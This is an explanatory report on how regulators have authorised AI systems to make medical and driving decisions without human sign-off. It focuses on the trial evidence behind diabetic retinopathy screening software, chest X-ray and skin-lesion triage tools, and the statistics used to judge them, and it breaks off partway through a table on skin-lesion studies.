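# When regulators let AI decide without human sign-off: the approvals and the evidence behind them

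## What it means to let an AI decide without human sign-off

Regulators have allowed a small number of AI systems to make consequential decisions without a person checking each one. For example, software screens people with diabetes for eye disease, and cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Two medical programs, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised two months apart in 2018, show how this differs from the more familiar use of AI as an adviser.

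Viz.AI Contact checks CT scans of the brain for signs of stroke. When it finds a suspected blockage in a large vessel, it texts a stroke specialist while the first doctor reviews the images as usual. The specialist must still review the scan on a clinical workstation. In announcing its decision on the software, the FDA warned against relying on it alone to make or confirm a diagnosis.

IDx-DR checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes and upload the pictures. If the pictures are good enough, the software returns one of two results, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*. It either reports more than mild retinopathy and refers the patient to an eye specialist, or reports a negative result and tells the patient to come back in twelve months.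 No specialist looks at the photographs, so a patient whose disease the software misses is also told to come back in twelve months.

### Decision authority and what resembles it

*Decision authority*, which IDx-DR has and Viz.AI lacks, is permission for a system's output to take effect without human sign-off. *Human sign-off* is a responsible person's approval of an individual decision before it takes effect. *Autonomous* AI works without sign-off, while *assistive* AI advises a person who makes the decision.

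An AI's authority to decide can cover a very small part of a patient's care. IDx-DR answers one question about one disease. In its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA told physicians to review the results and advise patients on referral, and warned that the software does not screen for glaucoma. A doctor is still involved, but may have no training in eye care and therefore little basis for overruling the result.

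The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, which classifies AI for the codes that describe medical services in the United States, divides autonomous AI into three levels by what a doctor must do about its output. At Level I, the AI offers a conclusion, and a doctor has to act before anything happens. At Level II, it starts the diagnosis or treatment and gives the doctor a chance to override it. At Level III, it starts treatment, and a doctor who disagrees must take the initiative to contest it. IDx-DR looks like Level I when it finds disease, since somebody has to make the referral. A negative result is harder to place, because waiting a year requires no action from anybody. In May 2026, after more than four years of applications, the association reported that its panel had accepted revisions to make the categories more distinct.

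Breast screening is an in-between case. Programmes across Europe have every mammogram read twice, and the Berlin company Vara holds a European certificate for software that acts as an independent second reader. A radiologist still reads every image, but the second reader no longer has to be a person. A newer certificate, which Vara (2026) announced in September, lets the software report clearly normal mammograms without any radiologist reading them.

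Human monitoring with the power to intervene is easy to confuse with decision authority, because in both the machine acts first. Cars are the standard example. The engineering body behind SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does what:

- **Level 0:** a person does all the driving, though the car may issue warnings or brake briefly in an emergency.
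- **Level 1:** the system steers or controls speed, but does not do both at once.
- **Level 2:** the system does both, while the driver watches the road, supervises and steps in when necessary.
- **Level 3:** the system does all the driving within its *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times for which its maker designed it. A person need not supervise but must take over when the system asks.
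- **Level 4:** the system does all the driving within that domain and also handles its own failures, for instance by stopping safely. Anyone in the car is a passenger.
- **Level 5:** the same, on any road and in any conditions that a human driver could manage.

A Level 2 car constantly makes small corrections that nobody approves beforehand, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver. This is true even if that person stops paying attention, because SAE International assigns roles by the system's design rather than by how people actually behave. At Level 3 the system does the driving but a person must be ready to take over, and at Level 4 nobody has to be. Manufacturers assign the levels to their own features, and SAE's standard describes the levels as technical rather than legal, so a Level 4 car does not necessarily have permission to be on the road.

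Many automated systems act without human sign-off or a regulator's permission. An email filter can throw messages away because no rule reserves that choice for a person or requires evidence before the filter is used. State and federal laws, however, limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals, as Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* Somebody has to change or suspend those rules before a chatbot can renew a prescription by itself.

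### The legal forms of a grant

Regulators can hand a decision to an AI in at least four ways, which differ a good deal in what the regulator vouches for.

**Marketing authorisation** covers a product for its *intended use*, meaning the exact purpose, users, patients and equipment that the regulator has accepted. IDx-DR was authorised for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, photographed with one camera model, the Topcon NW400. The regulator certifies that the evidence supports selling the device for that use, but does not license the software to practise medicine more generally.

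Both programs from 2018 went through the FDA's De Novo route, which is for new devices of low to moderate risk with no equivalent on the market. A De Novo decision also creates a new class of device and the rules for it. The rules for IDx-DR's class require developers to test under the expected conditions of use, train operators, and define how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Later products in a class can use the 510(k) route by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. In *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device*, the law firm Jones Day predicted that the IDx-DR decision would serve as a roadmap for other companies. The FDA later cleared other systems, including EyeArt (Bryant, 2020, *Eyenuk gets FDA nod for AI-based diabetic retinopathy screening tool*) and AEYE-DS,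 which works with a handheld camera (Retinal Physician, *FDA clears AI device for portable diabetic retinopathy screening*).

The European counterpart is the CE mark. For devices in the higher risk classes, an independent certification organisation, called a notified body, issues the certificate, whereas in the United States a government agency decides. Vara's new certificate covers only organised screening and excludes women who come in with symptoms. The evidence may not fit the permitted use as well as the certificate suggests. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, pointed out that the company's headline study tested a different mode of use. Vara calls that study, of 461,818 women, an important part of the evidence for the certificate.

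**An operating permit** lets a company run a service in a particular place. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues them for driverless cars. Under the rules in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must complete staged road testing and submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The permit certifies that the company has met those conditions, and the department can later limit the size of the fleet or the places, speeds and weather in which it runs.

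In **type approval**, an authority checks a design against written technical requirements, and the maker may then produce any number of copies without having each one examined. Aircraft need this kind of approval, and so do cars in Europe. American carmakers instead certify for themselves that they meet federal safety standards, which is one reason state permits matter so much in the United States. An approved aircraft or car may still need a qualified operator, and other rules may restrict where it can go.

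**A promise not to enforce a rule** gives the least assurance about a product. Utah offers one to Doctronic, a company whose chatbot handles prescription renewals. It does so through a *regulatory sandbox*, a time-limited scheme in which a regulator suspends certain rules so that a company can try out a product under supervision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) grants "regulatory mitigation only" and disclaims any endorsement or approval. The agreement runs for twelve months, and either party can end it at any time for any reason. Laws that it does not expressly waive stay in force, and people whom the software harms keep their legal remedies.

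Utah still made some judgement about safety. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) describes the task as evaluating whether a company can use AI "safely enough to merit temporary regulatory relief", which is a lower bar than showing that the product works as well as a doctor. The department also requires *escalation*, in which the system hands certain cases, such as those with conflicting information, to a physician. The system did not yet have authority to decide alone in July 2026, when Perrone reported that human doctors were reviewing every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page, lists what the chatbot may and may not handle.

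The table sets out the main medical and road cases.

| System | Date and regulator | Decision handed over | Decisions people keep | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | April 2018, FDA | Whether eye photographs show more than mild diabetic retinopathy | Further diagnosis, treatment, other eye diseases, patients whose images the software cannot grade | Innolitics |
| EyeArt | August 2020, FDA | Screening result for diabetic retinopathy | Treatment | Bryant |
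| AEYE-DS, handheld version | 2024, FDA | Whether retinopathy is serious enough for referral | Treatment | Retinal Physician |
| Doctronic | January 2026, Utah (non-enforcement) | Renewal of existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, once the phase of full doctor review ends | New prescriptions, controlled drugs, changes of treatment | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
| Driverless cars | Current rules April 2026, California DMV | The driving itself, within permitted conditions | Remote assistance, emergency orders to leave an area | California DMV |
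| Vara | September 2026, EU CE certificate | Reporting a screening mammogram as clearly normal | Every other mammogram, which at least one radiologist reads | Vara |

### The measures behind the approvals

Suppose 1,000 people take a test for a disease, and 100 of them have it according to the *reference standard*, the best available answer to score the test against. The test flags 90 of those 100, so its *sensitivity*, the share of diseased people it flags, is 90%. It clears 810 of the 900 healthy people, so its *specificity*, the share of healthy people it clears, is also 90%. The other 90 healthy people get a false alarm.

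Someone who receives a test result wants to know how likely it is to be right. Of the 180 people the test flagged, half are ill, so its *positive predictive value* is 50%. Of the 820 it cleared, 810 are healthy, so its *negative predictive value* is 98.8%. These figures depend on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 people had it, the same test would flag 9 of them along with 99 healthy people. The positive predictive value would drop to about 8%, and the negative predictive value would rise to 99.9%.

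The FDA's rules for IDx-DR's class of device require sensitivity, specificity, and positive and negative predictive values, all with confidence intervals. In the trial for that approval, the software flagged 173 of the 198 participants with the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%. The organisers deliberately recruited some people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find more serious disease, so the trial's predictive values would not carry over directly to an ordinary clinic.

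Negative predictive value can be misleading when software clears patients by itself. Constantin cites Vara's estimate that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal. A program that called every mammogram normal would therefore have a negative predictive value of about 97% while missing every cancer.

*Concordance*, the share of cases in which the AI and a human professional reach the same decision, can also be misleadingly high. If a doctor approves 95 of 100 renewal requests and refuses 5, while the software approves all 100, they agree 95% of the time even though the software failed to catch any of the requests the doctor refused. Utah's agreement addresses this by requiring Doctronic to report concordance separately for approvals and refusals. Concordance also doesn't show who was right when the two disagreed, and a mistake that both made counts as a success.

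All of these numbers depend on the *comparator*, the standard the AI is measured against, which might be an expert panel, an average practitioner or current practice. The FDA had Viz.AI's performance measured against two neuroradiologists; for IDx-DR, three trained readers graded a more detailed set of images by majority vote. The choice of comparator can change whether an AI looks better or worse. Software that finds 87 of every 100 cases does worse than a specialist who finds 95, but it is a large improvement for a patient whom nobody would otherwise have examined.

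Serious harms are rare, so a trial may record none. If no events occur in *n* independent cases, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper limit on the event rate at about 3/*n*. If the event has probability *p* in each case, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), so *np* is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996.

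After 300 cases without an event, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The first phase of Utah's plan covers 250 patients, according to Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits. If 250 independent cases passed without an event, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Showing that an event happens less than once in 100,000 cases takes about 300,000 cases without one. If one event occurs in *n* cases, the upper limit on the rate rises to roughly 4.7/*n*.

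The calculation assumes that the trials resemble later cases and that someone would have noticed any event. The second assumption is hard to meet in eye screening, because a missed case may not be found until the patient's next test a year later.

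## Clinical trials against an expert standard: diabetic eye disease

The FDA has authorised four products that diagnose diabetic retinopathy without a specialist looking at the pictures: IDx-DR in 2018, then EyeArt, AEYE-DS and, in July 2026, iPredict-DR. All four were tested in the same basic way. Researchers enrolled patients, ran the software on photographs of their eyes, and compared its answers with the grades of an expert reading centre that did not know what the software had found. Most medical AI reaches the American market with less evidence. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reported that only 34 of 1,357 AI devices with FDA authorisation had links to registered prospective trials, which enrol patients first and collect the results afterwards.

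### How IDx-DR works and how the FDA authorised it

An operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the macula, which provides sharp central vision. An algorithm checks whether the four pictures are clear enough and show the right part of the retina. If they don't pass, the operator tries again. In the trial, after three failed attempts, the operator gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and tried up to three more times.

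Once the pictures pass, separate detectors look for damage such as bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another algorithm combines their findings into one of the two answers, which the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018) quoted as "refer to an eye care professional" and "rescreen in 12 months". The threshold for referral is "more than mild" retinopathy, which means level 35 or above on a standard severity scale, or swelling of the macula, in at least one eye. If the software still cannot grade the pictures after the drops, it gives no result, and under its instructions the clinic should send the patient to an eye specialist.

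IDx, which made the software, applied to the FDA on 12 January 2018, and the agency made its decision three months later, on 11 April. The FDA had given the software "Breakthrough Device" status, which brings a faster review, according to the University of Iowa (2018), where the research behind the product began. The company is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells the product as LumineticsCore.

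The De Novo decision made IDx-DR a *predicate*, an existing product to which later applicants can claim equivalence, according to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*. They have to show that their product has the same intended use and that any technical differences raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness. They still need clinical data, because the rules for the class require it.

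### The 2017 trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the authorisation. IDx paid for the trial, several authors had ties to the company, and the FDA advised on the design. Between January and July 2017, the researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no known diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care practices across the United States. They excluded people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision.

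The camera operators were existing staff at the practices who had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. During the same visit, a certified photographer used a different camera to take three-dimensional photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina, and also took a scan measuring its thickness. Readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded these images by majority vote. Neither the photographers nor the readers knew the software's results. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial and kept the results from IDx until the end, so the company could not adjust its product during the trial.

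Of the 900 participants, 819 had both a full grade from the reading centre and an answer from the software.

| Software's answer | Disease, according to the reading centre | No disease, according to the reading centre |
|---|---|---|
| Refer | 173 | 65 |
| Rescreen in 12 months | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

These counts give the sensitivity of 87.4% mentioned earlier and a specificity of 89.5%.

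The 25 people the software missed mostly had milder disease. It flagged everyone at level 43 or above on the severity scale, including all 16 people with the most advanced form. But it missed one of the 29 people in whom the readers saw significant swelling of the macula.

The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, gives two reasons for accepting such misses. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening could still find it, and patients should be seeing an eye specialist every year. Both reasons depend on patients coming back, but the case for the product was that many don't. When announcing the decision, Malvina Eydelman, the FDA official responsible for eye devices, said that about half of patients do not see their eye doctor every year, Retinal Physician reported.

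### Did the trial show a sensitivity above 85%?

According to the FDA's summary, the performance thresholds were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Both results were higher, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.9% to 92.9%, so the true sensitivity could well be below 85%.

The statistical methods in the published paper explain how the trial could still succeed. The data had to rule out two null hypotheses, a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 85% and 82.5% were the alternative hypotheses, which the designers used to calculate how many patients they needed and also described as reflecting regulatory requirements. Each test was one-sided with a 2.5% chance of a false success, and the trial had to pass both.

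The software passed easily, as the lower limit for sensitivity in that test was 81.1%, well above 75%. If its true sensitivity had been 75%, it would have found 173 or more of the 198 cases less than once in 10,000 trials, but if it had been exactly 85%, it would have done so about once in five. The specificity result was stronger, because its lower limit of 86.5% exceeded both figures.

Abràmoff and colleagues wrote that the software "exceeded all pre-specified superiority endpoints" and listed 85% beside the sensitivity. The estimated sensitivity was above 85%, but the trial demonstrated only that the true sensitivity was above 75%, and the data support a figure of at least 81% or so. A reader could easily take the wording to mean that the trial had demonstrated a sensitivity above 85%.

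### Missing patients and deliberate recruitment

Eight participants did not finish the procedures, and another 73 finished but dropped out of the main analysis. For 40 of these, the reading centre had no complete grade. For the other 33, the software could not grade the pictures. (The FDA's summary gives this split in one place and 35 and 38 in another.)

To test how much the 40 ungraded people could affect the result, the researchers assumed that the reading centre would have contradicted the software every time. Sensitivity then fell to 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%. Even under this extreme assumption, the lower limit was still above 75%, though the estimate was below 85%.

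Ten of the 33 people whom the software could not grade had the disease. If the clinic follows the instructions and refers all 33, the whole process catches 183 of 208 cases, or 88%. If it lets them go home, it catches 173, or 83%. Clouded lenses contributed to the exclusions. Among the 73 excluded people, 48% had lenses that were cloudy or impossible to assess, compared with 10% of those in the analysis, so the headline accuracy is less reliable for people with cataracts.

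The trial also needed enough people with the disease to measure sensitivity, and the plan was to include 149. Recruiters sought out people with poorly controlled blood sugar, and 319 of the 819 people in the analysis were recruited this way. About 32% of those 319 had the disease, compared with 19% of the rest.

This kind of *enrichment* can make software look better than it is, because more severe disease is easier to see, or worse, if the healthy people it brings in have more borderline signs. The researchers planned a correction for specificity, which raised it to 90.7%, but none for sensitivity, because the purpose of enrichment was to find more severe cases. The FDA's summary nevertheless describes a sensitivity of 87.2% as "corrected for enrichment". I would put more weight on the misses being mostly mild cases, because sensitivity could be lower than in the trial at a clinic with a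 larger share of mild cases.

### How often a positive result is right

In the trial, 173 of the 238 people whom the software referred had the disease, a positive predictive value of 72.7%. An ordinary clinic should expect less. The calculation needs only the sensitivity, the specificity and the *prevalence*, the share of patients who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

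Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 24% have the disease, roughly as in the trial. The software flags about 210 of the 240 who have it and about 80 of the 760 who don't, so 72% of its referrals are correct. If only 10% have the disease, the software flags about 87 of the 100 who have it and 95 of the 900 who don't. Only 48% of the referrals are then correct, while the share of negative results that are correct rises from 95.7% to 98.5%.

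A prevalence near 10% is realistic. Part of EyeArt's trial enrolled patients in sequence, without seeking out sicker ones. At the eye clinics in that part, 10.5% of eyes had the disease and 37 of 80 positive results (46%) were correct, according to the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces.

The FDA did not regard false alarms as a significant risk to patients. A false alarm leads to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway, and a specialist decides on any treatment. False alarms mainly waste specialists' time and cause patients needless worry or travel.

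### Why the comparator was a reading centre

The ophthalmologists who would otherwise examine these patients miss many cases, so they would have been a flawed standard for judging IDx's software. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that the photographic standard identified.

EyeArt's trial later compared the software with ophthalmologists on the same patients. At ten sites, ophthalmologists examined participants' eyes in the usual way, after widening the pupils. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Lim, Regillo and colleagues, 2022) scored both the doctors and the software against grades from the same Wisconsin centre.

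| Who judged the eyes | Diseased eyes found | Healthy eyes cleared |
|---|---|---|
| General ophthalmologists | 35 of 170 (20.6%) | 607 of 608 (99.8%) |
| EyeArt, same eyes | 164 of 170 (96.5%) | 525 of 608 (86.3%) |
| Retina specialists | 22 of 37 (59.5%) | 182 of 184 (98.9%) |
| EyeArt, same eyes | 36 of 37 (97.3%) | 162 of 184 (88.0%) |

A trial can't show that software is more accurate than the doctors whose diagnoses serve as the reference standard. If the general ophthalmologists had been the standard, at least 129 of EyeArt's 164 correct referrals would have counted as false alarms, because the doctors had cleared those eyes.

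The doctors' figures warrant some caution. Several authors worked for Eyenuk, which makes EyeArt. The retina specialists saw only 37 diseased eyes, and the confidence interval for their sensitivity runs from 40% to 79%. A doctor who noticed retinopathy but graded it as mild also counted as having missed it. Most of the diseased eyes had moderate disease, so the study is weak evidence about how often doctors miss severe disease. The doctors also raised far fewer false alarms than EyeArt. The general ophthalmologists wrongly flagged one healthy eye, while EyeArt wrongly flagged 83.

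The choice of reference standard matters even when experts do all the grading. A nearly identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% in an earlier laboratory study, ten points higher than in the trial. The experts in the laboratory study graded the same flat images as the software, while the trial's readers had better pictures of a larger area and could find disease that did not appear in the software's images.

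The thickness scans identified 19 people with swelling at the centre of the macula. Readers at the reading centre had spotted only six of them from the photographs, and the software flagged 16. When the researchers added the scans to the definition of disease, the software's sensitivity was 85.9%.

None of these comparisons measures whether fewer people lose their sight. Such evidence is rare for medical AI generally. Shroff reported that researchers had evaluated only three of the 1,357 authorised devices on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Detection is more closely linked to patient benefit in eye screening than for many devices, because early treatment of retinopathy is known to work, but patients still have to reach a specialist.

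### Special controls and the limits of the permission

The FDA's rules for this class of device, known as *special controls*, apply to IDx-DR and every later product. Besides the accuracy tests, operator training and protocol for technical changes mentioned earlier, they require:

- **Software:** a hazard analysis, a full description of the algorithm, the camera specifications it needs, plans for handling failures, and cybersecurity.
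- **Consistency:** evidence of how much the results vary between operators and cameras.
- **Usability:** a test of whether the training improves how operators perform.
- **Labelling:** the trial results, instructions on image quality, and warnings that the device gives only a screening diagnosis, does not treat the disease, must not be used to look for other conditions, and makes follow-up care critical.

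The controls specify what a company must measure but set no minimum sensitivity or specificity, so the FDA judges whether the results are good enough.

To show that its software was consistent, IDx had three operators photograph 24 people ten times each, using two cameras. The software gave the same result every time for 23 people and nine times out of ten for the other.

The intended use follows the trial closely, with the same kind of patients, the same camera and only one disease. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged cup in the optic disc, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and six of them got a negative result from the software, with advice to come back in a year. So did 13 of the 26 people with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues estimated that about two of the six would have some form of glaucoma, but stressed that the trial was not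 designed to measure this. A patient could easily take a negative result to mean that their eyes are healthy, which explains the FDA's warnings about other eye diseases.

### What the FDA asked of later products

Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists eight FDA authorisations in this class up to August 2026, including updates to existing products. There were none in 2025 and one in 2026. The table compares the main trial results, but these come from different groups of patients, so small differences between products mean little.

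| Product and year of authorisation | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, 2018 | 87.4% (81.9–92.9) | 89.5% (86.9–93.1) | Innolitics |
| EyeArt, 2020 (primary care, enriched group, counted by eye) | 92.9% (87.1–97.5) | 85.6% (82.2–89.1) | Innolitics |
| AEYE-DS, 2022 (tabletop camera) | 93.0% (83.3–97.2) | 91.4% (88.2–93.7) | Dvey-Aharon and colleagues |
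| AEYE-DS, 2024 (handheld camera, later trial) | 93% (80–97) | 89% (85–92) | Dvey-Aharon and colleagues |
| iPredict-DR, 2026 | 85.6% (80.3–89.7) | 91.8% (89.4–93.6) | FDA |

Eyenuk designed its EyeArt trial for a De Novo application because IDx-DR was not yet on the market when the trial began. By 2020, Eyenuk could claim equivalence to IDx-DR instead. EyeArt gives a result for each eye and has a second output for vision-threatening disease, so Eyenuk needed evidence for both. Physics World's *Commercial AI system enables autonomous detection of vision threatening diabetic retinopathy* gave the trial's preset thresholds as a sensitivity above 90% and a specificity above 82.5%.

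The FDA's summary of EyeArt breaks down the results in more detail than its summary of IDx-DR. To match the intended use, the analysis excluded patients from retina clinics and people with a recorded history of retinopathy, among others, which reduced the number of participants from 942 to 655. It reported results separately for primary care and eye clinics, and for patients enrolled in sequence and those enrolled while enrichment was allowed. The group closest to routine primary care had only 45 people and 11 diseased eyes. The software found all 11, but with so few, the confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 74%.

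Eyenuk also needed new evidence to add a second camera. It ran another prospective study, of 171 people, for a 2023 version that works with a Topcon camera as well as the original Canon, according to Innolitics' *EyeArt v2.2.0*.

*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports the three trials behind the two clearances of **AEYE-DS**. Many of the paper's authors work for the product's maker. The goals were a sensitivity above 82%, which was lower than IDx's goal, and a specificity above 87%, which was higher. In the tabletop trial, both confidence intervals lay entirely above the goals. In the later handheld trial, the estimates met the goals, but the lower confidence limits, 80% for sensitivity and 85% for specificity, did not.

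The tabletop trial's percentages correspond to 53 of 57 diseased people detected. AEYE-DS has a higher estimate than IDx-DR, but its interval is wide because the IDx-DR trial included far more diseased people, 198. The prevalence in the tabletop trial was 12.3%, and 60% of positive results were correct. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues say the software uses one photograph per eye, but Innolitics attributes the same results to two in its page on the 2022 clearance.

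Handheld cameras are cheaper and easier to fit into a busy clinic, but switching to one can reduce accuracy. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 trial at eight primary care sites, in which the maker of IDx-DR tested a new product that uses a handheld camera, LumineticsGo. The camera took one picture per eye, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, who are competitors, cite a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 82% from that trial. LumineticsGo is not among the eight authorisations.

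The FDA (2026) cleared iPredict-DR on 2 July, after its maker, iHealthScreen, compared it with a 2021 version of IDx-DR. In the main analysis of 871 people, the software found 184 of 215 cases, a sensitivity of 86%. This figure may be slightly low, because the analysis counted people with unreadable reference photographs as having the disease unless the software could not grade them either. The software works with one camera, the iCare DRSPlus, and its operators need at most half an hour of self-training, compared with four hours in the IDx-DR trial.

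The application also included cybersecurity work that the IDx-DR summary does not mention, such as modeling likely threats and trying to break into the system. Its consistency study was larger, with 50 people, but success required only 80% agreement. When three operators photographed the same eyes, overall agreement was 91%. EyeArt's figure in a similar test was 90%, so for roughly one eye in ten, the result of either system could depend on who took the picture.

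The later products therefore had to supply more detail about consistency, cameras and security, but they did not have to be more accurate than IDx-DR, the first product. Equivalence was enough, even after EyeArt and AEYE-DS had reported higher sensitivities. iPredict-DR entered the market eight years after IDx-DR with a sensitivity about two percentage points lower, a difference well within either trial's margin of error.

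## Software that decides only the cases it is surest of: chest X-rays and skin lesions

The retinopathy products give a result for every patient whose photographs they can grade. Two products with European clearance decide a narrower set of cases by themselves. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the reports for chest X-rays in which it finds nothing abnormal. DERM, from the London company Skin Analytics, discharges patients whose skin lesions it classifies as harmless. Clinicians handle the rest. False alarms do fairly little harm, because a doctor would have looked at those cases anyway. The main danger is that the software closes a case it should have passed to a clinician.

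### How the confidence threshold works

This kind of software can score each X-ray by how likely it is to be abnormal. It clears only the X-rays that score below a chosen threshold, without a radiologist's review. Raising the threshold saves radiologists more work, but the software then clears more abnormal X-rays by mistake.

Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them normal. The software closes 24.5% of the normal ones at the strict setting below and 52.7% at the loose setting. Those percentages are the two ends of a range in HCPLive's *AI tool can rule out unremarkable pathology on chest X-ray*. The other figures are illustrative.

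| Setting | Normal X-rays closed | Abnormal X-rays closed by mistake | Share of closed X-rays that are abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 122 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Middle | 235 | 5 | 2.1% |
| Loose | 264 | 10 | 3.6% |

Moving from the strict to the middle setting closes another 117 X-rays, of which 4 (about 1 in 29) are abnormal. Moving from the middle to the loose setting closes only 34 more, but 5 of those (about 1 in 7) are abnormal. The overall error rate at the loose setting is still only 3.6%, because it averages these riskier closures with the safer earlier ones.

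The results also depend on the mix of patients. If 900 of the 1,000 X-rays were normal, the strict setting would close about 220 of them and miss an abnormal one about once in 5,000 X-rays.

HCPLive's range comes from a Danish study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, led by Louis Plesner of Herlev and Gentofte Hospital in Copenhagen. The researchers used X-rays of 1,961 patients at four hospitals from the first twelve days of 2020. Two chest radiologists, who did not know the software's output, labelled each X-ray as remarkable or unremarkable. The researchers classified the hospitals' original reports in the same way, to compare the software's misses with those of the radiologists who wrote the reports.

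When the researchers set the software to the same sensitivity as the radiologists' reports, it missed more critical findings than the reports did, according to HCPLive. Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads* reported that a stricter setting, with a sensitivity of 95.4%, reduced critical misses to roughly 1%. Matching radiologists' overall miss rate is therefore not enough to make a threshold safe, because the software's misses may be more serious.

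### ChestLink and normal chest X-rays

ChestLink received its CE mark in 2022 as a class IIb device, the EU's second-highest risk class. Oxipit said that the software reports X-rays with no abnormalities "without any involvement from a radiologist".

The public evidence behind the certificate is thin. Startup Reporter's *ChestLink AI Will See You Now* described supervised pilots in the United States and five European countries, covering more than 500,000 X-rays. The software was to report about 30% of cases on average, and Oxipit expected fully autonomous use to begin in early 2023. Nobody can tell from the number of X-rays how many abnormal ones the software would have closed. Sectra's *Oxipit* gives a sensitivity of 99.9%, but Sectra is not a neutral source because it bought Oxipit in April 2026.

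Before a hospital switches ChestLink on, Oxipit runs it on the hospital's own past X-rays, sometimes a couple of years' worth, and estimates how many the software could have closed with high certainty. This precaution is sensible because the patient mix matters so much. The company expects to automate between 15% and 40% of daily reporting.

An independent test gave a much lower figure. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues ran ChestLink on existing X-rays from 1,529 patients. It could have removed up to 28% of the normal X-rays from radiologists' workload (AuntMinnie, *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*). Most X-rays in the sample were abnormal, so this was only 6% to 12% of the total, depending on the patient group (Links Medicus, *Study shows potential for autonomous reporting of normal chest radiographs*, 2023). The rate was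 highest for outpatients, at 11.6% (Radiological Society of North America, 2023).

A healthier mix of patients cannot by itself explain the gap with Oxipit's 30%. If ChestLink closes 28% of normal X-rays, it would close only 28% of all X-rays even at a hospital where every one was normal. To reach 30%, it must have closed a larger share of normal X-rays, either because they were easier or because the threshold was looser.

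In a news release that AuntMinnie quoted, Plesner said the group could not find a single X-ray on which the software made a major mistake. But ChestLink would have closed only about 90 to 180 X-rays without a radiologist in this study. By the rule of three, finding no major mistakes in that many X-rays is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.6% to 3.3%. The study also used old X-rays, so no patient went without a radiologist's report because of it.

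### DERM and harmless skin lesions

In the UK's National Health Service (NHS), family doctors urgently refer patients they suspect have skin cancer. About 6% of these patients turn out to have it, according to *Committee discussion* from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use.

Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying attachment. DERM then classifies it as one of several types of cancer, pre-cancer or benign lesion, choosing the most serious if it has features of more than one. A patient with a benign result leaves the urgent route with advice on what to watch for, and an NHS dermatologist reviews the pictures of everyone else, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). DERM can't assess lesions on the palms, soles,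 nails or mucous membranes, or under hair. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent route are ineligible for DERM.

Skin Analytics' *Regulatory Certification* says DERM received a CE mark as a class III device, the highest risk class, in February 2025. The main comparative studies had already been published, including one by Marsden and Kemos (2024) that compared DERM with *teledermatology*, in which dermatologists judge photographs remotely. The table gives NICE's figures for detecting cancer, with 95% confidence intervals.

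| Study | Who judged the lesions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-003 (2023) | DERM | 96.0% (92.6–98.0) | 45.0% (39.5–50.6) |
| DERM-003 (2023) | Dermatologists, face to face | 93.8% (90.0–96.3) | 77.4% (72.4–81.8) |
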